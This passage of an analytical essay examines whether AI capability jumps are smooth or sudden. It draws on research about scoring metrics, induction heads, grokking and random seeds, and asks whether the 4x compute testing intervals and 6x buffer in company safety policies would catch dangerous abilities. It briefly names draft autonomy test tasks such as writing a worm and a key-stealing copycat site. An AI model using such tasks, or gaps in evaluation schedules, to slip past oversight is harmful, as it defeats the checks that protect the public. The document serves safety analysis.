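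Critics had also said that any curve would look smooth if enough model sizes were plotted, since adding one parameter to a million-parameter model cannot transform it. Wei grants that this may be true in theory, but replies that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part of the curve. He claims that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. If he is right about the unpredictable behaviours, a 4x step is already too large for a developer who watches only the final score.

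Wei's last group of examples involves jumps that he thinks no change of metric would remove. Scores on some BIG-bench tasks jump even under metrics that give partial credit. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it gives zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the answer has no run of four words to match. In their simulations, BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

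But Wei also shows a task, converting text into the phonetic alphabet, on which the loss itself has a large kink. The Stanford argument depends on loss being smooth, so it cannot explain that case. It also cannot explain tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before rising sharply, because if *p* rises steadily, *p*^*L* cannot fall.

### Tasks that succeed or fail as a whole

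Wei's point about exact match matters more for a compute limit than for the dispute about emergence, because many real-world outcomes are all-or-nothing. An attempt to break into a computer network fails if any necessary stage fails, and a program with one fatal bug does not run. The effects on society therefore depend on whether a model completes the whole task, however smoothly its underlying skill improves.

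If a task has 30 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step wrong 14% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time (0.86^30). If the error per step falls to 2.3%, it will complete the task about 50% of the time (0.977^30). The rise in single-step success from 86% to 97.7% would look like ordinary progress on a chart, even though the model has gone from almost always failing the whole task to completing it half the time.

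Whether this could happen within one 4x step depends on how fast the model's loss on that particular task falls. Under the Stanford formula, the chance of complete success is *e* raised to the power of minus the total loss on the answer. If a 4x step multiplies that loss by some factor *r*, a success rate of *a* becomes *a*^*r*, regardless of how long the task is. That makes it possible to calculate the largest rise that one step can cause:

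| Loss on the task after a 4x step, compared with before | Largest possible rise in success from that step |
|---|---|
| 93% | from 36% to 38% |
| 50% | from 25% to 50% |
| 25% | from 16% to 63% |
| 6% | from 5% to 83% |

The first row uses the rate at which average loss falls under the 2020 scaling law, which is too slow to produce a jump under any of these metrics. GPT-3's loss on three-digit addition fell much faster. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 80% with about 14 times the compute, which implies that loss on the answers fell by roughly three quarters each time compute quadrupled, close to the third row. On this estimate, an intermediate model with 4 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model would have got about half the sums right, slightly more than the 40% that constant growth in the odds of a correct answer would give.

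So strict scoring explains only part of the jump in addition accuracy. It hides early progress, but the steep rise also requires the model to learn addition much faster than it learns text in general.

Under the same formula, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formal version of this result: if the error on each part of an answer falls as scale to the power −α, success on an answer with *k* parts becomes visible under exact match at *k*^(1/α) times the scale needed for a one-part answer. If the error halves with every 4x in compute, an answer ten times as long needs 100 times the compute to reach the same score.

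### How well the chain of steps describes real tasks

The 30-step example assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Some evidence suggests that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, behave roughly like this. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks.

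*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success varied with task length across 36 model-task pairs, in more than 10,000 trials. A constant proportional decline fit 28 of them best. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length.

Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, so they do better on long tasks than his first model implied and worse on short ones. This makes the jump considerably smaller for a given increase in time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% on tasks of 15 minutes. On the type of curve that METR fits, this fourfold difference in length means that the odds of success grow in proportion to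 the time horizon. Raising success from 1% to 50% on tasks of a given length would then require a time horizon 99 times longer, compared with 6.6 times longer if the chance of failure were constant throughout a task.

The gentler curve is an average over many tasks, however, and a single task may behave differently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same average curve whether the chance of failure within each task falls, stays constant or rises. To tell these apart, researchers need repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the runs were independent. A model therefore tends to be reliably able or reliably unable to do a given task. The average score on a benchmark can rise gently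 while particular tasks flip from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which matters to a safety team that is worried about one particular task.

People can also retry. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a task with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if a model gets the same result on nearly every run of a task, retrying helps much less, and the attacker has to wait for a model that can do the task.

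### Who would see the jump coming

The Stanford argument offers a way to foresee jumps, provided someone measures the smooth quantity and knows how it translates into success. Suppose a developer's latest model gets 14% of the steps wrong on the 30-step task, and the error has halved with each 4x in compute. The next three models under a 4x rule should have errors of 7%, 3.5% and 1.75%, and should complete the task 11%, 34% and 59% of the time. The developer can calculate these figures before training starts, and prepare safeguards for the second model or approach it with a smaller increase in compute.

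Another developer with the same models might run the whole task 100 times and count successes. The expected count is one, and the chance of seeing none is more than one in three. The developer could not tell from that result whether the next model will succeed 2% of the time or 50%. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly advise researchers to forecast with continuous metrics, or to collect a lot of test data if only an all-or-nothing metric is suitable.

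The forecast in the first case is possible because someone knew the steps. Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because the digits of the answer are the steps and anyone can check them. Barak argues that for many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, people may not know how to divide the task into simpler and more predictable parts until somebody has solved it. A developer might predict its next model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks that model will be the first to solve. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, goes further and questions whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability.

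The difficulty is greatest for dangerous abilities. The Georgetown explainer cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing plans for biological attacks, which the organisers then scored. The models available at the time did not seem to help. Finding a continuous measure that would show at what scale a future model would start to help is much harder than counting correct digits. The explainer also notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics for arithmetic only after they had seen the jumps. For a dangerous ability, a developer would need the metric before the jump, and would first need to think of testing for that ability.

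## 2022 to 2025: jumps that remain when the scoring is smooth

Several teams switched from strict to smooth scoring and found that some sudden jumps in ability remained. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain every jump, and these results reopened the question of whether smaller increases in compute would divide the remaining jumps into smaller ones.

### A threshold in prediction loss

The most careful test came from Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University. Earlier comparisons had mixed models that differed in training text and design as well as in size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du's team trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, varying only the models' size and the amount of text. The three main models had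 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions.

On eight of the 12, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start of training as prediction loss fell. On the other four, no model did better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and scores then began to climb. Two of the four were exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The other two were sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve when the team plotted scores against loss, but not when it plotted them against compute. The team summarised the pattern as

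score above chance = *f*(*L*) if *L* < *η*, and 0 otherwise

where *L* is the prediction loss, *η* is the threshold and *f* rises as *L* falls. The formula would fit a leap at the threshold as well as a bend. Berti and colleagues write in their survey that performance "abruptly improved" there, but Du's team describes a gradual climb. The evidence is therefore for a bend, where progress starts suddenly but the score itself does not leap.

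These curves are more useful for judging a limit on compute steps than those of the widely spaced GPT-3 models. After the first trillion tokens, Du's neighbouring copies differ by less than 5% in compute, so a large jump between them is unlikely.

Du's team also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests. A developer with only those models would have had no reason to expect the gradual climb. If the 2020 scaling law applied, a single 4x increase in compute would lower a model's loss from 2.3 to about 2.14, taking it from guessing to the start of real ability. Because the four tests shared a threshold, the same increase could start progress in several subjects at once.

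### Smooth scores that measure the wrong thing

Du's team then rescored the two exams with smooth measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed at chance until the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved before the threshold, but Du's team argued that this improvement was not progress on the exam.

On a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all four. If each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average score of 1.5. A model that always gives 25% to every option gets 0.75, which is much better, although neither model has used the question. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning to spread probability evenly across the options, and only a score below 0.75 is evidence that it has any knowledge of the answers.

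Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, and argue that only the largest model did better than giving every option equal probability. This argument is less certain because they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled its scores. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to another smooth measure, a model's loss on the correct option alone. That loss falls throughout training, but so does the loss on the wrong options, because the model is learning what answers look like in general. The two losses diverge only late in training.

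These objections show that a smooth curve is weak evidence against a jump unless the smooth score measures the ability in question, though they don't establish that every reported jump is real.

Du's team applied smooth scores only to the two exams, not to the word problems. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the program splits text into tokens, so other developers cannot adopt the number. The team could not confirm the threshold in other model families, because the largest of the openly published Pythia models had not beaten chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released copies of its LLaMA models saved during training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Du's largest model took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, similar to GPT-3 and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Du's team warns that larger models may have no new tipping points.

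In a second experiment, reported by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the model memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Model size also had a critical value. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot have created them.

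### Thousands of models and no sharp transition

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) used published scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, instead of studying a few controlled models. They fitted smooth curves of score against number of parameters, and none of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores rose unevenly and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and around 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder tests, scores then declined.

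MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests on which Du's team found a threshold, were among the six easier benchmarks. The two results are compatible because averaging over many model families can hide a jump that occurs in each one. If five families jump from 0% to 80% on a test at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters respectively, their average rises by a steady 16 points with each doubling in size.

The sample makes such blurring likely. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) describes what appears to be the same set of 1,186 models from a public leaderboard. About 63% were fine-tuned, meaning that developers had trained an existing model further, so many of the entries were probably variations on a few originals. About 54% belonged to the Llama family, and only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. Parameter count is also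 a poor stand-in for training compute, as Chinchilla had shown. The fitted curves are smooth by construction, so they would turn a sudden step into a slope.

The decline in scores among the largest models probably has more to do with who trained the models of each size, and how well, than with scale. Sun and Wang's result is good evidence that open models in general don't jump in capability at any particular parameter count. It is little evidence of what will happen when one developer scales up its own training recipe, which is the case a compute limit has to cover.

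*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found no jumps, but its method could have missed them. It tested one family of program-writing models at four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code and describing changes to code. It counted an ability as emergent only if its scores lay, on average, more than 10 points from a straight line. In one worked example, the exact-match scores for fixing bugs were 0%, 0%, 0% and 1%, too low to show a jump. The rule could also classify a large jump as ordinary growth, because even scores of 0%, 0%, 0% and 80% would lie less than 10 points from the best straight line on average.

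### Induction heads and grokking

Benchmarks show only that a score has changed, but in very small models researchers can look for the part of the network that changed with it. The best-understood case is the *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that let the model use information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley".

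This takes two heads in sequence. The first gives every token a record of the token before it. The second searches those records for the current token and copies the token whose record matches. Neither head is much use for this without the other, which helps explain why the skill appears abruptly.

Olsson and colleagues found a short window of training in which the heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text. In that window, the models got better at predicting tokens that repeated an earlier pattern and worse at predicting tokens that broke one. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and it also appeared when they trained some of the small models on different text.

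Later work isolated the mechanism further in toy models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small network to label an item using two labelled examples in its prompt. The network first learned to choose between the two labels at random. Then, just as induction heads formed, its loss dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of such a network to 19 quantities and found that three of them, which together make up an induction head, accounted for the drop in loss. When only those three could change, the head formed slightly sooner.

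This abruptness is genuine and shows in the loss, but it is predictable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers varied the number of texts that a model processes at a time, *B*, and the length of each text, *C*. The number of training updates before the heads formed was close to

updates = *T* × *B*^β × *C*^γ

where *T*, β and γ are fitted constants. Three runs with different random starting points gave nearly the same answer. A sudden change can therefore be foreseeable if people know the mechanism and have watched it happen many times, and nobody is in that position with an ability that appears for the first time in a frontier model.

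*Grokking* is a delayed version of the same kind of event. Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts that the networks first memorised the sums they had seen and got others right only by chance. Much later in training, when the loss on the training examples was already close to zero, they suddenly could solve sums they had never seen.

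Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers as rotations and added the angles. This let them measure how much of the method was present at each point in training. It built up steadily while the test score stayed flat. The score jumped only near the end, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Someone with the right measurement could therefore have tracked the network's progress before the jump.

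Grokking usually needs many passes over a small set of examples, whereas large language models see most of their text once. In Du's corpus, 93.4% of the documents never repeated. But Du and colleagues point out that a model may master some patterns in its text, such as addition, while still learning the rest. Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that produced grokking in reasoning from several real-world facts. Grokking could therefore occur for particular skills during a large training run, but there is little evidence that it does.

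In November 2025, Hong and Hong reported a further transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare one letter at a time. Several statistics about its output, such as average word length, shifted together at one point in training, when the model switched from producing fragments to producing real words. The loss showed nothing unusual. The evidence is thin because it comes from one tiny model. One of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, is also open to the metric critique, because a word counts only if every letter is right.

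### Tasks that need several skills at once

One rare skill barely moves average loss, as with GPT-3's addition, but it is less obvious why many sudden arrivals should add up to a regular curve. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns a very large number of separate skills in order of how often they help to predict text, an idea that *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the solvable models of emergence. Let the *k*th most useful skill be needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1). Once a model has the first *n* skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the skills that it lacks, and adding up their frequencies gives

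remaining loss ∝ *n*^−α

which is a smooth scaling law made entirely of small jumps.

If α in this formula is 0.1, doubling the number of skills lowers the remaining loss by about 7%, roughly what the 2020 scaling law predicts for a 4x increase in compute. So even if a compute limit kept the fall in loss this small, half of the new model's skills would be absent from its predecessor. Most of these skills would be obscure, though some could still be harmful. Their total effect would usually be gradual, which fits Google DeepMind's judgement that large jumps across many abilities at once are rare.

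Tasks that combine skills can turn one small arrival into a large change. As with the tokens of a long answer, the probabilities of getting each part right multiply, but here they can differ widely. For a task that needs *k* skills, with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ,

chance of success = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ

If a task requires four skills, a model that is 95% reliable at three of them and 2% reliable at the fourth succeeds 1.7% of the time. A successor that is 95% reliable at all four succeeds 81% of the time. When models learn the missing skill abruptly, changing the metric will not smooth out the jump.

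In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal treat each piece of text as drawing on a few random skills. They derive from the scaling laws that competence at combinations of skills should improve about as fast as competence at single skills, which is more reassuring than the multiplication above. But a thousand skills make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, far more than any developer could test one by one, so a model could be competent at a combination that nobody has checked.

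An average can also stay flat because two trends cancel. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, scores on the easy questions rose and then fell, while scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, so the average barely moved. It rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to improve again. The sudden rise came from averaging the two groups, and a developer who looked at them separately would have had some warning.

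### Sudden in one run, gradual across many

Nearly all the published curves have only one model at each size. Training that model again with a different *random seed*, the number that determines its initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training text, would produce a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at each size to see what happens to the jumps.

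In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common score jumped at the size where the successful group became the larger one.

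A researcher who trains a single model at each size will usually get a score close to that most common one. The published curve then jumps even though the chance of success has changed smoothly. On a second task, counting, the same procedure gave an almost straight line with one random seed and a sudden jump with another.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao's team replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This contradicts the view that the metric causes every jump. The split also undermines the idea that an ability appears at a fixed scale, because some small models acquire it and some larger ones do not.

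The chance of success still jumped at three layers. No model with fewer layers could extend its addition to longer numbers, but some three-layer runs could. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum size at which a model can learn the task, which can be well below the size at which most runs learn it. By the same logic, the thresholds in Wei's catalogue may mark where a typical run succeeds, and a lucky run might have shown the ability with much less compute.

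Training hundreds of large language models would cost far too much, so the team used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters instead. They randomly reset some of the final parameters and trained each model further on a mix of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about 25% or better. The larger model succeeded consistently at 10%. Its loss on MMLU also fell into groups, whereas ordinary pre-training loss varied smoothly from run to run.

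This experiment is less impressive than the addition one. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The larger model also trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so size was not the only difference. But format probably does not explain Du's threshold, because scores on another test with a similar format improved from the start of training.

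*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports abrupt jumps, in models trained in the ordinary way. The study used Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable moments during training, when a model learned the attention pattern that a task needed.

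This creates a case for compute limits that neither a steep curve nor a fixed threshold covers. Suppose that, for four successive models under the 4x rule, the chance that a training run learns some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The chance rises in moderate steps, but each released model either has the skill or lacks it. If the runs are independent, the skill has a 10% chance of first appearing in the first model, 27% in the second, 38% in the third and 23% in the fourth. The developer could give an honest forecast and still be unable to say which release will bring the change.

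Halving the compute step would not halve the jump in this case. It would add models in between, each with its own chance of learning the skill, so the skill would tend to appear at a lower level of compute. Training several small models from different seeds would help. If 5% of runs at a small size learn the skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs will learn it, which would warn the developer that the skill is within reach. Researchers have since tried several ways to forecast skills from such precursors.

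### Training time, compute and frontier models

Much of this evidence concerns change during a single training run, while the 4x rule concerns the difference between finished models.

| Finding | What the researchers varied | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores leave chance at a loss of about 2.2 (Du and colleagues) | Progress through a run, compared across three model sizes | 32 billion parameters |
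| No sharp transition across open models (Sun and colleagues, and later Sun and Wang) | Model size, across many families | 180 billion in the first dataset |
| Induction heads form suddenly (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and later work) | Time within a run | Mostly small or toy models |
| Real words replace fragments (Hong and Hong) | Time within a run | 3.6 million |
| Runs split into successes and failures (Zhao and colleagues) | Random seed, model size and training mixture | 1.5 billion |
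| Abilities appear when a model learns an attention pattern (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*) | Time within a run and random seed | 410 million |

Transitions within a training run are related to jumps between model generations because compute accumulates during a run. But a transition within a run matters for the next generation only if the previous model stopped short of it. Under the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer with four times the compute doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text, so only transitions within that last doubling of text are newly in reach. Induction heads form in tiny models after short training, and every frontier model will have passed that point long before its release. They are evidence that networks can reorganise abruptly, but not that the next fourfold increase in compute will bring such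 a change.

Jumps should also be easier to see in small models than in frontier models. A toy network learns one task, so its single transition stands out in every graph. A large model learns many skills at different times, and on a broad benchmark these should average out. Zhao and colleagues also found that successful runs came to dominate as models grew, so chance should matter less for skills well within a model's capacity. It should matter most for skills at the edge of what a model can learn, which are the skills a new generation is likely to bring.

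No experiment has measured how often this happens at the frontier, since a developer normally trains only one model of each generation. Researchers also haven't identified a mechanism for most reported cases. Berti and colleagues favour counting an ability as convincingly emergent only when an identified internal mechanism explains it. They note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested this way, so nobody knows how many resemble induction heads and how many seemed emergent only because of the scoring or the wide spacing between models.

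## 2023 to 2026: compute intervals in company safety policies

In 2023 and 2024, while researchers were still disputing how common sudden jumps are, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a multiple by which compute could grow before they would test their models again for dangerous abilities. Such a multiple makes sense only if ability grows roughly in step with compute, and iterative deployment depends on the same assumption.

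### The argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The company expected powerful AI to speed up progress throughout the world and thought a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. It reasoned that if each system is only somewhat more powerful than the last, people can see what the technology does well and badly, the economy can adapt, and governments can write rules, and that people can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

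By 2025, OpenAI was also defending the approach as a way to learn. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it does not expect theory alone to predict every problem, so it has to test its systems in the real world as well as in the lab.

Both arguments depend on each model resembling the last. Learning from releases also requires that people can recover from the first serious mistake. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi saw big advantages in the approach, but he thought the biggest danger was that a company would fail to anticipate what was coming in exactly the most dangerous situations, "where something discontinuous happens".

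OpenAI also came to view its handling of GPT-2 differently. In 2019, it held back the language model and released only a smaller version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce deceptive and abusive text at scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution" and blamed it on having imagined AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, releasing a model in stages doesn't require a belief in smooth progress, and a careful company would also do it when it can't tell how large a jump in capability it has made.

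### Approximate continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their plans on an assumption they call *approximate continuity*. This means that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. They write that if AI went straight from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, people would very probably fail to foresee some major problem.

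If the assumption holds, a company can plan for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale and leave the rest for later. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before its models become good at hacking. Releasing models helps the company plan, because users collectively tend to discover abilities that it missed.

Less predictable gains require wider safety margins, which at some point become impractical for any company. Shah and colleagues can still accept a sudden gain if it stays within a narrow ability, the model doesn't go from incapable to reliable at a task in a single jump, and such surprises are rare enough that handling them is practical. They reason that the harms they worry about most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, and that a model with one new skill will usually still lack others that the plan needs.

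That reasoning gets weaker as models improve. Gaining one skill needed for an attack changes little if the model still lacks many others, but a great deal if it was the last one missing. In the earlier example of a task that requires four skills, a jump in the single missing skill raised success on the whole task from 1.7% to 81%. A history of harmless narrow jumps is therefore limited evidence that the next one will be harmless.

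### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues argue from the history of technology that when thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving something, the work divides into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem usually leaves the others as bottlenecks, and where progress on one can substitute for progress on another, the gains average out. Researchers also tend to pick the easy improvements first. To check this argument, Shah and colleagues cite Grace and colleagues, who searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on things people were trying to improve. The search found several jumps equal to more than a century of progress at earlier rates, but Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely.

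This supports continuity in the overall quality of AI systems, which companies are trying to improve. It is weaker evidence for continuity in abilities that nobody is aiming for, and many dangerous abilities are by-products of general training. Shah and colleagues also accept that the historical pattern might not hold after a large enough change in how people build AI, in which case they would have to rethink their whole approach.

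Their second piece of evidence is that scores on broad benchmarks rarely jump. Owen (2024) extrapolated scores on BIG-bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three underlying factors account for most of the variation in eight benchmark scores, and that the main factor rises smoothly with compute across five orders of magnitude.

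An error of 20 points is large for a safety forecast, since a developer who expects a score of 40% could get 60%. The results also concern averages, and Owen found that scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

Shah and colleagues base their view of emergence partly on Schaeffer's argument that strict scoring produces most of the apparent jumps, and partly on their own search of the literature. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was at most 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, and describe two. GPT-3 did this on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, with more than ten times the compute of the model before it. GPT-4 did it on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse, probably with about ten times the compute of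 GPT-3.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Shah and colleagues note that few new models use that much more compute than existing ones.

Going from chance to above 90% is a demanding definition of a dramatic jump. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition does not meet it, though most people would be surprised if a hacking skill improved that much between two releases. Both examples involve about a tenfold increase, which is reassuring because a 4x rule would have required at least one model in between. But few published experiments have models spaced closely enough to show whether such a jump can happen within a single 4x step.

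Shah and colleagues concede to earlier critics of smooth metrics that researchers may find these metrics only after the useful score has jumped, and that the useful score is what matters in practice. They add that academic studies usually hold prompts and supporting software fixed while varying scale, so the gains from one real product to the next may be larger than the published curves suggest.

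Finally, they find no convincing reason why future AI should break the pattern. They think the best candidate is a threshold effect, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. Prompting a model to reason step by step began to help only above a certain scale, which was the point where it overtook the ordinary method. The average performance of step-by-step reasoning had been improving smoothly before then. Threshold effects are also common in other technologies, where large discontinuities are still rare.

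They judge the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust", but warn that no theory rules out jumps. That judgment seems fair for general ability, though there is much less evidence that any single dangerous ability develops continuously.

The approximate continuity assumption also allows large jumps in ability between successive models, which a limit on training compute would need to prevent. The assumption concerns growth relative to all inputs, including research effort. If AI could do expert machine-learning research, abilities might jump within a short calendar time, but Shah and colleagues would not count that as a discontinuity, because research effort would have jumped too. They expect to need AI's help with safety work to keep up. Under a 4x rule, automated researchers could find better methods between two successive models, so the second could be far more capable and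 approximate continuity would still hold.

### A test every 4x, with a 6x buffer

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ARC Evals, now called METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The policy defined a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories. If a model came close to the abilities of the next level, Anthropic would need to have that level's safeguards in place or pause training.

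A company can't test a model continuously, since serious tests take time and may require extra training. Anthropic therefore committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months regardless. It estimated effective compute by tracking measures such as prediction loss. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 4x increase lowers loss by about 7%, so a drop of roughly that size would have triggered new tests.

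Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, a margin it called a 6x *safety buffer*. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, so that the tests should give a warning at 10^26. In the worst case, the company tests the model just short of 10^26, finds nothing, and next tests it just short of 4 × 10^26. The tests now give a warning, with effective compute still a third below the dangerous level. The company can therefore keep training while the tests run, until effective compute has grown by another 1.5x.

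If the tests triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the tests proved too cautious, it would write new ones. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down access to the model's parameters and consider deleting them.

OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI promised tests at every 2x increase in effective compute during training runs. According to the summary *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company would first train models further to bring out dangerous abilities, then test them with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every 6x increase in effective compute and every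 three months of fine-tuning progress.

These multiples only determined when a company had to test again. A developer whose model passed could continue through several 4x increases in a single training run, which the 4x rule would forbid.

### How much warning the buffer gives

Anthropic set the buffer in units of compute, but tests produce scores. To convert between the two, a company has to know how steeply scores rise with compute, which is what the dispute over emergence is about.

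On a logistic curve, the *log-odds* of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Going from 1% to 50% raises the log-odds by

ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.6

which means that the odds grow 99-fold. To do this within one 4x step, or two doublings, they must grow about tenfold with each doubling. Going from 1% to 10% takes a gain of 2.4 in log-odds, or an elevenfold growth in the odds, which is about 3.3x per doubling. GPT-3's odds of getting three-digit additions right grew by about 2.8x per doubling, so a rise from 1% to 10% in one step would be only slightly steeper than a case already on record. If the curve stays that steep, the next 4x step takes the model from 10% to 55%. A developer who sees 1% and then 10% should expect the dangerous model next.

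Anthropic's alarm for autonomous abilities shows where on such a curve a real test might fall. The draft tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours, included setting up a copycat website to steal access keys and writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily make a model with a 10% success rate much more reliable. The alarm was set to go off when a model passed half the tasks.

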